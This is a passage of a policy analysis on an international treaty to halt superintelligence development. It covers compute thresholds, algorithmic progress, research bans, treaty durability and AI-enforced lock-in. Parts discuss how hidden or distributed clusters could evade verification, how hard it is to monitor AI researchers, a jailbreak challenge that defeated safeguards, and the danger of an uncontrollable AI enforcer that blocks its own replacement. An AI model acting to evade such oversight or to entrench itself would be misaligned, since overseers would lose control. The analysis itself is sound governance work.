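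Leaving the treaty openly would raise the same difficulty. The draft requires a departing country to give 12 months' notice, surrender or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and accept that others may attack if it pursues superintelligence. A small country might comply under pressure, but the United States or China could keep its chips. Scher and colleagues mention ways to make that harder, including shut-off devices that each could use against the other and data centers in third countries, but leave them out of the draft in favor of what they call minimal deterrence. The parties would have to put such measures in place early, because a great power already planning to leave would have little reason to accept them.

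## Falling compute requirements and the control of research

Counting chips protects people only while dangerous AI takes a lot of chips to build. Researchers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so developers need less computation each year to reach the same capability. This trend, called algorithmic progress, weakens a fixed limit on computation even if everyone obeys it.

### The arithmetic of erosion

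Suppose the compute needed for some capability falls by a factor of r every year. A task that takes N chips today will take N/r^t chips after t years, if training lasts equally long. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated r at about 3 for language models. At that rate, a task that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need 16, the largest cluster the MIRI draft leaves unregistered, after about eight years. It would need only one after ten and a half. Other rates give very different dates:

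| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 1,000 chips are enough | Years until 16 are enough | Years until one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 9.8 | 18.6 | 24.5 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 20-fold | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

Violations of the treaty would become hard to detect well before 16 chips were enough to train a dangerous AI, because a site with 1,000 chips can already pass for a hotel or hospital from the air.

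A limit on FLOP weakens in the same way. At the threefold rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP four years from now would produce a model that takes about 80 times as much computation to train today. To hold capability steady, the parties would have to lower the ban threshold to 10²² FLOP after about four years. Sixteen H100s can do that much computation in a week, so the lower limit would have little effect unless inspectors also registered smaller clusters.

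### How fast methods are improving

The threefold rate comes from Ho and colleagues' data, which ended in 2023 and covered only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites a range of 2- to 6-fold a year from a 2024 study, but most newer estimates are higher.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models released from 2023 to 2025 to measure how quickly the compute needed for a given level of capability fell, tracking the models that had reached each level with the least compute so far. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. The paper forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure was between 2 and 200. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated about 6-fold a year using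 a statistical model, though its other methods gave 10- and 20-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho reviewed all these estimates and gave a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50.

He doesn't trust any of the numbers very much. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, so a trend may rest on only a few models. One such trend implied a 30,000-fold improvement a year. Developers can also tune a model to do well on tests without making it much more useful.

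Distillation complicates the estimates further. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the larger model it was distilled from, with about 3 percent of the training compute. Once a larger model exists, a small one can take very little compute to train, but this doesn't help anyone surpass the largest model. If a treaty came into force before anyone had built a dangerous system, nobody would have one to distill. The highest estimates are therefore a better guide to how quickly today's capabilities will spread than to how quickly the compute needed for an unprecedented one will fall.

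### Gains that appear only at scale

Some of the measured progress may depend on large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models to see how much worse they performed, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold, making the total less than a hundredfold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

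Much of the rest came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The other was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

If this pattern holds, a ban on large runs would also slow the improvement of algorithms. But the researchers ran experiments only up to 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to 10²³. Their "small" runs were also far smaller than anything the treaty would regulate. In a week, an unregistered cluster could do a run 10,000 times larger than their largest, and would probably get much of the benefit of scale.

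Tom Davidson of Forethought also doubts that the effect is large. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he considers what happens when algorithms keep improving but training compute doesn't grow, as it wouldn't under a halt. He guesses that AI companies compare new methods with fairly recent ones, so only a little growth in compute can inflate the result. In his hypothetical example, correcting for this inflation reduces a gain of about threefold a year to 2.5-fold.

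Better data seems to matter more than better model designs, at least in small runs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using combinations of public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient and newer methods 3.7 times, for a combined gain of about 1.9-fold a year. The table's low figure of 1.6-fold comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which held both data and model size fixed. A treaty can't count on progress being that slow, because developers can change both.

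### The evidence of late 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analyzed the figures two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026). It found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since February, roughly seven times as fast.

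Larger training runs also reduce loss, so a faster fall in loss doesn't necessarily mean that methods are improving faster. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a less alarming explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary research and a backlog of unused compute took effect at once. If so, the pace should slow again. However, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks that more efficient use of compute is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss also leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

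More direct evidence came from Anthropic on December 4. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used far less. A reader quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more.

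10,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months, and verifiers currently couldn't rule out a hidden site of that size. A secret project could therefore repeat some of the most advanced training of 2026 if it had Anthropic's methods and data. Whether it could get them depends on how the treaty's parties handle research.

### Better chips, scattered training and released models

Better and cheaper chips also make a fixed limit harder to enforce. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing speed that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. Each H100-equivalent therefore gets cheaper, though a task still takes the same number of them. Newer chips also need less space and electricity for the same computing speed. At $30,000 per chip, the hardware for a task that takes 100,000 H100s costs $3 billion. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips keep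 getting cheaper at the current rate, the hardware for the same task will cost $500,000 in about six years.

Developers might also spread training over many small clusters. A hundred unregistered clusters of 16 H100s could do 10²⁴ FLOP in a week between them if they lost no time to slow connections. One cluster alone would take two years. The draft would treat the hundred as a single illegal cluster, but inspectors would have to discover that they were working together.

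The 10-billion-parameter models that startups have trained this way are still small. By a common rule of thumb, training one on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a fiftieth of what DeepSeek-V3 took. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists several possible responses. Governments could register smaller clusters, or limit the memory of unregistered clusters to make it harder to train large models on them. Internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled operator might disguise it.

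The spread of finished models is harder to reverse. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. Barnett reports that the parameters, or "weights", of the best freely downloadable models take up to about a terabyte of storage. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a model of that size, fewer than the draft's limit of 16.

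The parties can accept this as long as the released models aren't dangerous, and Barnett thinks they still aren't. If a company released a dangerous model, the parties couldn't recall the copies and would have to monitor every small cluster capable of running it.

### What the MIRI draft would ban

MIRI proposes restricting the research itself. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady improvement in algorithms. The transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the rate of threefold a year. They also worry that somebody will find an entirely different approach to AI that needs far fewer chips.

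The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- training across scattered sites, or in ways meant to evade the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

The treaty's technical staff would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research and let the staff review it. Governments would have to prevent banned research, and nobody could fund, teach, host or publish it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would remain unrestricted if it didn't advance general AI abilities. The staff could change the categories as the field developed.

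The list of approved techniques for medium-sized training runs would help with enforcement. If inspectors found an unfamiliar algorithm in a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, that would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

But inspectors would miss most of the early work on a new algorithm, because a researcher could do it without starting such a run. Patel and Han's largest runs took 10¹⁹ FLOP each, which 16 H100s can do in about ten minutes. The researcher would run into difficulty later, because many ideas that look good in small models fail in large ones.

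### Interviews, auditors and whistleblowers

Because small experiments are hard to detect, the draft relies heavily on watching the people who might do them. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or were working on related ones, and the researcher's own government could have someone present. The treaty's staff would track where these researchers worked. The United States and China would also place auditors inside high-risk organizations, such as former AI companies.

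Anyone who reported a violation in good faith would be protected from dismissal, prosecution and other retaliation. Confidentiality agreements couldn't prevent such reports, and parties would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. They counted a total of 2,708 contributors credited on six leading models, then allowed for companies that don't publish contributor lists. They think the number critical to the most advanced work is in the hundreds.

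Interviewing 5,000 people four times a year would take about 100 interviewers if each did 200 interviews a year. That is fewer than the few hundred inspectors the IAEA employs. Extending the interviews to the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences would take 1,400 interviewers.

The smaller list might miss important people. If better data accounts for much of the progress, the companies that prepare data matter too, and one of them, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue in a year. It is unclear from the draft whether collecting better data counts as improving a training method. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that even governments with nothing to hide may not let inspectors into classified programs. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people exploring a new approach on ordinary computers might escape notice.

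### When AI does the research

Interviews are much less useful if the researcher is an AI. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its Claude models had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Davidson concludes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI labor has already roughly doubled the speed of research.

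The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes a project in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers worked for five to seven days on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent and the humans by 23 percent. IFP also cites a simple METR forecast that AI will be able to do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. IFP cautions that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's tests had not shown AI capabilities improving any faster than before.

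A government could then run a secret program with a dozen people supervising thousands of AIs doing research, and nobody on a list of 5,000 people would have to disappear, which might otherwise reveal the program.

Verifiers could respond by watching the chips that run the AI researchers. A large program would need a large cluster, and inspectors could examine samples of the work in a declared data center. AI researchers also need compute for experiments, and Davidson thinks a shortage of it could still slow them down, although it hasn't so far. Watching chips would therefore partly replace watching people. It would do little to control a model that could make important discoveries on 16 H100s, which is why Barnett and the MIRI draft both call for stopping before anyone trains one.

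### The case against a research ban

The most obvious objection to restricting research is that governments would be policing ideas. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" and acknowledge that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computing. They also say penalties may need to be severe, and in a footnote they suggest the parties might consider treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

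The boundaries between restricted and permitted research would be difficult to draw. A method for making medical AI train faster might also work for general-purpose AI, and a researcher may not know in advance what an experiment will show. Officials who could redefine the categories would have great power over an entire science, and cautious universities would probably avoid some permitted work.

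Scher and colleagues defend the ban by citing the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. But the courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Scher and colleagues also mention American controls on cryptography, which the government relaxed in 1996. Cryptography is the closer comparison because it also had many civilian uses and anyone with a computer could work on it.

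Their main reply to concerns about authoritarianism is that the alternative is worse. They expect that without a treaty, a private company would build superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people would control it, if anyone could. To limit abuse, they would keep the restrictions narrow and public and require several countries to share control.

This is a reasonable defense of having a treaty, but it doesn't show that the treaty needs a research ban. Their erosion argument makes a stronger case for the ban. If algorithms kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and governments would have to monitor them or give up. Interviewing several thousand specialists is much less intrusive than monitoring everybody's computer. But if the ban didn't work, people might end up with both the interviews and the monitoring.

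IFP prefers a less drastic approach, in which governments would identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If companies crossed a threshold, governments would encourage them to move people and chips to safety research or new applications. This would be easier for a democracy to accept, but it would only slow the fall in compute requirements.

### Publishing the research instead

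Plan A would instead make nearly all AI research public. Anyone could also run the same experiments as a company's own researchers, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a METR researcher. The models' parameters would stay secured, even from researchers.

Open research would make many violations easy to spot. Competitors have the expertise and the motive to notice when a company breaks a rule, and they wouldn't need to know in advance what to ask. METR currently has to send companies written questions, justify each one, and wait for answers that lawyers have reviewed. The parties could also see how quickly compute requirements were falling and adjust the limits in time. Under a ban, the best methods might be secret, and the parties would not know how small a dangerous project could be.

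The drawback of this openness is that a hidden project would also get every published improvement. backslashN argues that Anthropic's figures are a problem for Plan A, which assumes that anyone with enough chips to use the published methods will be under inspection. With 10,000 hidden H100s and Anthropic's methods, somebody could already train a model close to the frontier. That model wouldn't be superintelligent, but each new publication would let the same chips do more. Plan A's openness is therefore safe only while too few chips escape inspection to train a dangerous model with published methods.

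Outside auditors offer a compromise, since they can examine research without publishing it. METR did this at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep the methods from spreading to other developers. Under a treaty, however, China would probably want to send its own auditors, who could take what they learned home.

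## How long such a regime could last

Even if a treaty kept up with better algorithms, it could end because a government no longer wanted it. The MIRI draft is meant to be "of unlimited duration", but that only means it has no expiry date. The argument for a supreme authority requires prevention that never fails, which is a much stronger condition.

### The arithmetic of lasting

Suppose a regime has the same chance, p, of failing each year, either because the treaty collapses or because someone builds an uncontrolled system despite it. Its chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, for any p above zero. Cutting the risk from 1 percent a year to 0.1 percent raises the chance of lasting a century from 37 percent to about 90 percent. The chance of lasting a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000 at the higher risk and 37 percent at the lower.

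A regime has a real chance of lasting forever only if its yearly risk of failure falls fast enough that the sum of all future risks is finite. For example, the risk might be 1 percent a year in the first decade and halve every decade after that. The first decade adds 0.10 to the sum, the second 0.05, the third 0.025, and the total never exceeds 0.20. When the yearly risks are small, the chance of surviving them all is about e^(−total), which in this example is e^(−0.2), or about 82 percent.

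The regime would not last indefinitely if its yearly risk of failure fell too slowly. If that risk were 1 percent in the first decade, half of 1 percent in the second, a third of 1 percent in the third and so on, the sum of the yearly risks would grow without limit.

| Yearly risk of failure | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent, constant | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
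| 0.1 percent, constant | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 1 percent, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of that in later decades | 75% | 59% | 0 |
| 1 percent, halving every decade | 82% | 82% | 82% |

The risk might fall if inspectors got better instruments or if rivals came to trust each other. But the risk could easily rise under a treaty based on counting chips, because dangerous training would need fewer chips each year and, in Gan's model, the time to respond to a secret program shrinks.

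### How arms treaties have ended

The history of arms control gives a rough idea of the political part of the risk.

| Treaty | What it limited | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Size and guns of warships | 1923–1936 | Japan gave notice |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Defenses against long-range missiles | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew |
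| START I | US and Soviet, later Russian, long-range nuclear weapons | 1994–2009 | Expired |
| New START | US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 2011–2026 | Expired |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Spread of nuclear weapons | Since 1970 | Still in force, though North Korea left |

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines most of these treaties as models for an AI agreement. The Washington Naval Treaty is a useful comparison because it set numerical limits on ships that nobody had built yet, much as a FLOP limit would apply to future AI. No party could end the treaty before the close of 1936, and ending it required two years' notice. Several parties broke it, in spirit or outright. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the naval race resumed.

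The United States left the ABM Treaty after President George W. Bush said the treaty kept the country from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states. It left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, which Russia denied.

New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. It ran for ten years plus the single five-year extension it allowed, though Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American violations. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026 (Ibrahim, *From Treaty to Uncertainty*, 2026). It was the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) reports that the US administration had little interest in another deal with Russia alone because it wanted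 to include China, whose arsenal had more than doubled in five years to about 600 warheads. A US–China agreement on AI could likewise be hard to renew if a third country caught up.

Only the INF Treaty ended mainly over an accusation of cheating. Most of the others ended because a government decided that the limits no longer suited it or because the term ran out, and better inspections wouldn't have prevented either.

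The five treaties that ended were in force for a total of about 104 years, or one ending per 21 years, which is a risk of about 4.8 percent a year. At that rate, an AI treaty that began in 2029 would have a 58 percent chance of reaching 2040 and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a century. If the risk started at that level but halved every decade, the treaty would still have only a 38 percent chance of lasting forever. Five treaties are a very small sample, and two of them expired on dates set in advance. Still, one member of the Plan A team made a similar estimate for a US–China deal. He gave it a 35 to 40 percent chance of collapsing or becoming badly impaired within five years, with the two outcomes about equally likely, which implies a risk of collapse of roughly 4 percent a year.

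The NPT is the best evidence that a treaty can last. Its initial term was 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Among some 190 members, only North Korea has used the exit clause. It gave notice in 1993, suspended the notice before it took effect, and left in 2003, although many governments still don't recognize the withdrawal. But the NPT requires little of the five nuclear powers it recognizes, which kept their weapons. An AI treaty would restrict the strongest countries most, as did the treaties that ended.

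### Surviving a collapse

Countries can continue to limit their weapons after a treaty ends. Just Security's *Arms Control After New START* notes that the first US–Soviet agreement on long-range weapons, in 1972, was meant to last only five years. The United States never ratified the successor agreement, signed in 1979, yet both sides largely kept to its limits until 1986. The next binding treaty on those weapons didn't take effect until 1994.

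If governments can repair a collapsed AI treaty before anyone builds superintelligence, the yearly risk of final failure is the chance of a collapse multiplied by the chance that the repair comes too late. With a 4.8 percent chance of collapse each year and nine in ten repairs succeeding in time, that risk is about 0.5 percent. The regime's chance of surviving a century is then about 62 percent, compared with under 1 percent if no collapse could be repaired.

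Nuclear arsenals grow slowly enough that gaps of several years between treaties are tolerable. AI may advance too quickly for that, especially under Plan A, where chips keep accumulating and a few weeks without a treaty could be too long. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement therefore proposed destroying much of the world's stock of AI chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. If the deal then collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, which would give them time to revive it. Scher and colleagues also think closing down the chip supply chain could give other countries a decade or more to stop a violator, but they decided against it to balance effectiveness against cost and political appeal.

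A member of the Plan A team replied that the idea might be as good as Plan A, but worried about hidden chips. A secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more in a world where nobody else had any. The reader answered that most chips probably fail after about five years and that the project couldn't replace them. That is a good answer if inspectors can keep new chip factories from opening, which should be easier than finding old chips.

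### Buying years or decades

The leading proposals don't depend on lasting forever. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, *AI 2040*, the scenario that presents Plan A, says that treaties can't. It argues that even a well-run halt to all AI progress would plausibly collapse within about a decade, and that development should resume under good conditions rather than during a crisis. It also estimates that a secret project using the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors had missed would take somewhat more than a decade to become decisive. Astral Codex Ten adds that nuclear war and engineered pandemics remain possible while people delay an AI that might help prevent them, which is a reason to limit the delay to decades rather than centuries.

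Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for a halt lasting decades, since nobody knows how long the safety research will take. They say a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough. They concede that making their agreement last as long as necessary "may not be practical", and that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk of a secret project and the risk of ending the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

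Some people are more hopeful about a long halt. The reader who wanted to dismantle the chip industry thought the world would probably improve in the meantime, and that in a hundred years the United States and China might be as friendly as France and Germany are now. His model was Europe's progress since 1926. But that century included the Second World War, and an AI treaty would have to survive anything similar.

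### Deciding when to lift the limits

A temporary treaty has to end at the right time. If the parties lift the limits too early, they may cause the catastrophe the treaty was meant to prevent, even if nobody cheated.

Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for a proven record in safety research, expert agreement on the methods and a cautious, globally monitored project before lifting the restrictions. They would also want strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous AI, and governments could add other conditions, such as a plan for mass unemployment. The parties would review the treaty every three years, but any amendment would need the consent of every member of the Executive Council, so either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place.

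Under Plan A, governments would have to be very certain that AIs at the level of top human experts were fully aligned, meaning that they reliably pursued the goals people intended, before giving them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. People would continue to run everyday policy. Building superintelligence would require stronger proof. The scenario puts both steps around 2040, but Astral Codex Ten says that if the trusted AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

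In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, predicts that humans working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and push ahead when they should back off. He thinks Plan A's best chance is to produce evidence alarming enough to make leaders switch to a full halt.

An inspector could not simply measure any of these conditions. Finke found that past treaties offer little help, because none of those he surveyed says what would count as achieving its purpose. They mostly deal with a country that wants to leave before that point. He compares possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily the parties could verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve, and whether they have worked before. A fixed end date is easy to verify but has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the last months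 preparing to race. Progress in safety research tracks the danger much better but is harder to verify.

One of his examples shows how a reasonable test could mislead. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had relied on the first result, the parties would have lifted the limits because of a safeguard that soon failed.

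Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years. During that time, a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would cover uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the organization's proposal, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. Finke takes the idea from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries promised to study the ozone layer before they knew what to restrict. They agreed on binding limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, and no country has left either agreement. Finke's limits on AI, however, would apply from the start.

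A short commitment would be easier for governments to accept, but it is risky to let the limits lapse if the parties disagree. Finke's plan does this, so a country that wanted to race could refuse every proposal and wait. Disagreement after five years would also be a likely sign that the safety problem was still unsolved. Under the MIRI draft, the limits stay in place if the parties disagree.

Finke would let a country leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken so far. This provision is meant for cases where a country outside the treaty is catching up. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice and the surrender of large chip clusters. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would include no withdrawal clause. Leaving would then normally be unlawful, but nobody could easily force the United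 States or China to stay.

### Letting AI keep the agreement

The best argument that a treaty could last indefinitely is that AI could run it instead of people. Treaties run by people can fail because governments change their minds, officials retire, and each generation has its own priorities. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI could remove these causes of failure. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and concludes that an institution run by such AIs could pursue a fixed goal for millions of years. One of its example goals is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

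The argument has three steps. First, the founders could preserve exactly what they meant by storing AIs that understood the agreement and could judge cases nobody had foreseen. Error-correcting codes would protect their files, and copies in many places would survive any local disaster. Second, AIs could do all the institution's work, so it wouldn't depend on staff with ambitions of their own. Third, if most of the world's economic and military powers set up the institution and let it defend itself, it could stop anyone from building a rival.

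The AIs' goals might drift as they learned. The institution could guard against this by running a fresh copy of the original AI for important decisions, or by asking many copies with different experiences and following the majority. If each of 11 copies had an independent 10 percent chance of having drifted, the majority would be wrong about once in 3,400 decisions. With protections like these, the risk of failure might fall quickly enough for its sum over time to stay finite. But voting doesn't help with a flaw that all the copies share from the start.

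An institution that never drifts also has trouble correcting its founders' mistakes. Finnveden and his co-authors warn that an institution with badly chosen values could itself be an existential risk, and that a very cautious one might halt philosophy or technology to avoid questions it couldn't answer. A treaty's drafters would have to fix its purpose and leave details such as the FLOP limit open to revision.

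Legal scholars have discussed a more modest idea called treaty-following AI. Each country would keep its own AI systems, but those systems would refuse orders that broke the treaty. An AI managing a data center, for example, wouldn't start a forbidden training run even if a new president demanded it. This would protect the treaty against a change of government without creating a new institution. But the president could replace the AI or retrain it, so other countries would have to verify which system was in charge.

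Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes another way a regime could become permanent. If people settled other star systems and defense there were always stronger than attack, whoever held a system at the start could keep it indefinitely. Such settlement would come far too late to help a treaty meant to control the arrival of superintelligence.

The main objection to AI enforcement is that it depends on people having already solved alignment, the problem the treaty is meant to allow time to solve. Before trusting an AI to enforce a permanent ban, people would have to know that it would keep to its purpose under pressure, in situations nobody had tested. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that people currently understand less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling other people. It claims only that an AI-enforced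 institution is feasible, given enough time and effort on alignment.

The objection is weaker because the enforcers wouldn't need to be superintelligent. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes AIs of roughly human ability, which should be easier to test and contain. People might learn to trust such AIs decades before they could trust a superintelligence, and Plan A depends on that gap. The MIRI draft, however, aims to stop development before anyone builds AIs that can automate AI research, and AIs able to run a worldwide inspection system could probably do that too. Its parties would have to relax the ban to get an enforcer that could make it permanent. If they wrongly trusted that enforcer, they would have given an AI they couldn't control the power to stop anyone from replacing it.

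## Whether the regime would amount to a singleton

A treaty that could never fail would have to stop every government from building superintelligence, including those that signed it and later changed their minds. Proponents of a supreme authority argue that only a singleton could do this. The treaty's supporters want to keep governments separate, and whether that is compatible with a treaty that could never fail depends partly on what counts as a singleton.

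### Rules without a ruler

Bostrom wrote his essay on the term "singleton" in 2005 and published it in a journal the following year. The single decision-making agency at the top of his singleton could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

A treaty on AI chips seems to fall well short of Bostrom's definition of a singleton, since its inspectors couldn't tax anyone or move a border. But his examples are looser than the definition suggests. Besides a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic, he includes a superintelligent machine that guarantees security and otherwise interferes so little that people hardly notice it. He also includes a moral code with nobody in charge of it.

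The code would require its followers to favor one another. If enough people adopted it and could monitor and enforce compliance, everyone else would gain by joining, and the code could spread worldwide. Bostrom says it would be a singleton if it prescribed enough to make world society act in a coordinated, goal-directed way. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* makes the same point about global norms that provide for their own enforcement.

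The MIRI draft works similarly. Countries outside the treaty are not allowed to own AI chips that could lead to superintelligence, so they have a strong reason to join, and the members monitor one another. A successful treaty might be a singleton even without a president or parliament if a self-enforcing rule counts as an agency, but it might not be if an agency has to be somebody who makes decisions.

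Bostrom's text supports the broad reading, but only for a code that coordinates world society as a whole. A ban on one technology leaves governments free to disagree about almost everything else. Nearly every country follows the Montreal Protocol on ozone, and nobody would call that a singleton. The protocol also tolerates some failure. In 2018 scientists discovered that somebody was still producing the banned chemical CFC-11. Later measurements traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell sharply by 2019. The parties to an AI treaty might not get a year or two to correct a violation, so they would need much stronger powers.

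The broad reading also makes the argument for a supreme authority nearly true by definition. Bostrom says all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, and keeping everyone from building an uncontrolled system is one of those problems. If any arrangement that reliably solved it were a singleton, then only a singleton could solve it. But that wouldn't establish whether people had to accept a world government. A more useful question is what powers a regime would have, and over whom.

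### Five questions about power

Whether the regime would amount to a singleton depends mostly on five things: whether members can leave, whether they can block its actions, who can change its rules, how wide its authority is, and whether anyone can defeat it by force. Nobody could leave, block or defeat a complete singleton, and it would set its own rules and could apply them to anything.

The table gives the MIRI draft two columns, because the answers for the United States and China differ greatly from those for everyone else.

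| | MIRI draft: US and China | MIRI draft: other members | Plan A | IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a member leave? | Yes, and nobody could easily take its chips | On paper, but it loses its chips and the ban still applies | Yes, at the cost of its new data centers | Yes, with three months' notice |
| Can a member block action? | Yes, by veto, though not an attack | No | Yes, if it is strong enough to refuse | Five countries can veto UN penalties |
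| Who can change the rules? | Both together | The council, without their consent | Governments, by bargaining | Governments, each of which must ratify a change to the NPT |
| How wide is its authority? | AI training, chips and some research | The same | AI research, compute, robots and new downloadable models | Nuclear material and related sites |
| Can anyone defeat it by force? | Possibly | Almost certainly not | The US or China could, at great cost | Yes; the agency has no forces |

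The IAEA is nowhere near a singleton. Its 35-member board can vote to find a country in violation, but it has to ask the UN Security Council to impose penalties, and any of the council's five permanent members can veto them. Iran has kept inspectors away from its bombed sites for more than a year.

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would each keep most of their independence, because either can veto decisions by the council or the treaty's technical staff. The vetoes make the ban hard to weaken but also hard to enforce against either country.

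For a country such as Brazil, the council would be a world government for AI, rather than an arrangement with a rival as it would be for the United States. The council could invite Brazil to a discussion but wouldn't have to give it a vote. It could ignore amendments Brazil suggested and put its own into effect without Brazil's consent. In an emergency, the Director-General could lower the training limits at once, for up to 30 days. Brazil would remain subject to the prohibition even if it left the treaty, because the other members could still attack any project it started to build superintelligence.

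Scher and colleagues defend this inequality on the grounds that it reflects who has power over AI today and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They expect other powerful countries to negotiate for seats. Each new member would make the council more representative but would also add a veto. Suppose each member had an independent 90 percent chance of approving a justified inspection. Two members would both approve 81 percent of the time, five would all approve 59 percent of the time, and ten only 35 percent. The council could avoid this by putting some matters to a majority vote, but then the United States and China would have to accept being outvoted.

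### Plan A's weaker center and wider reach

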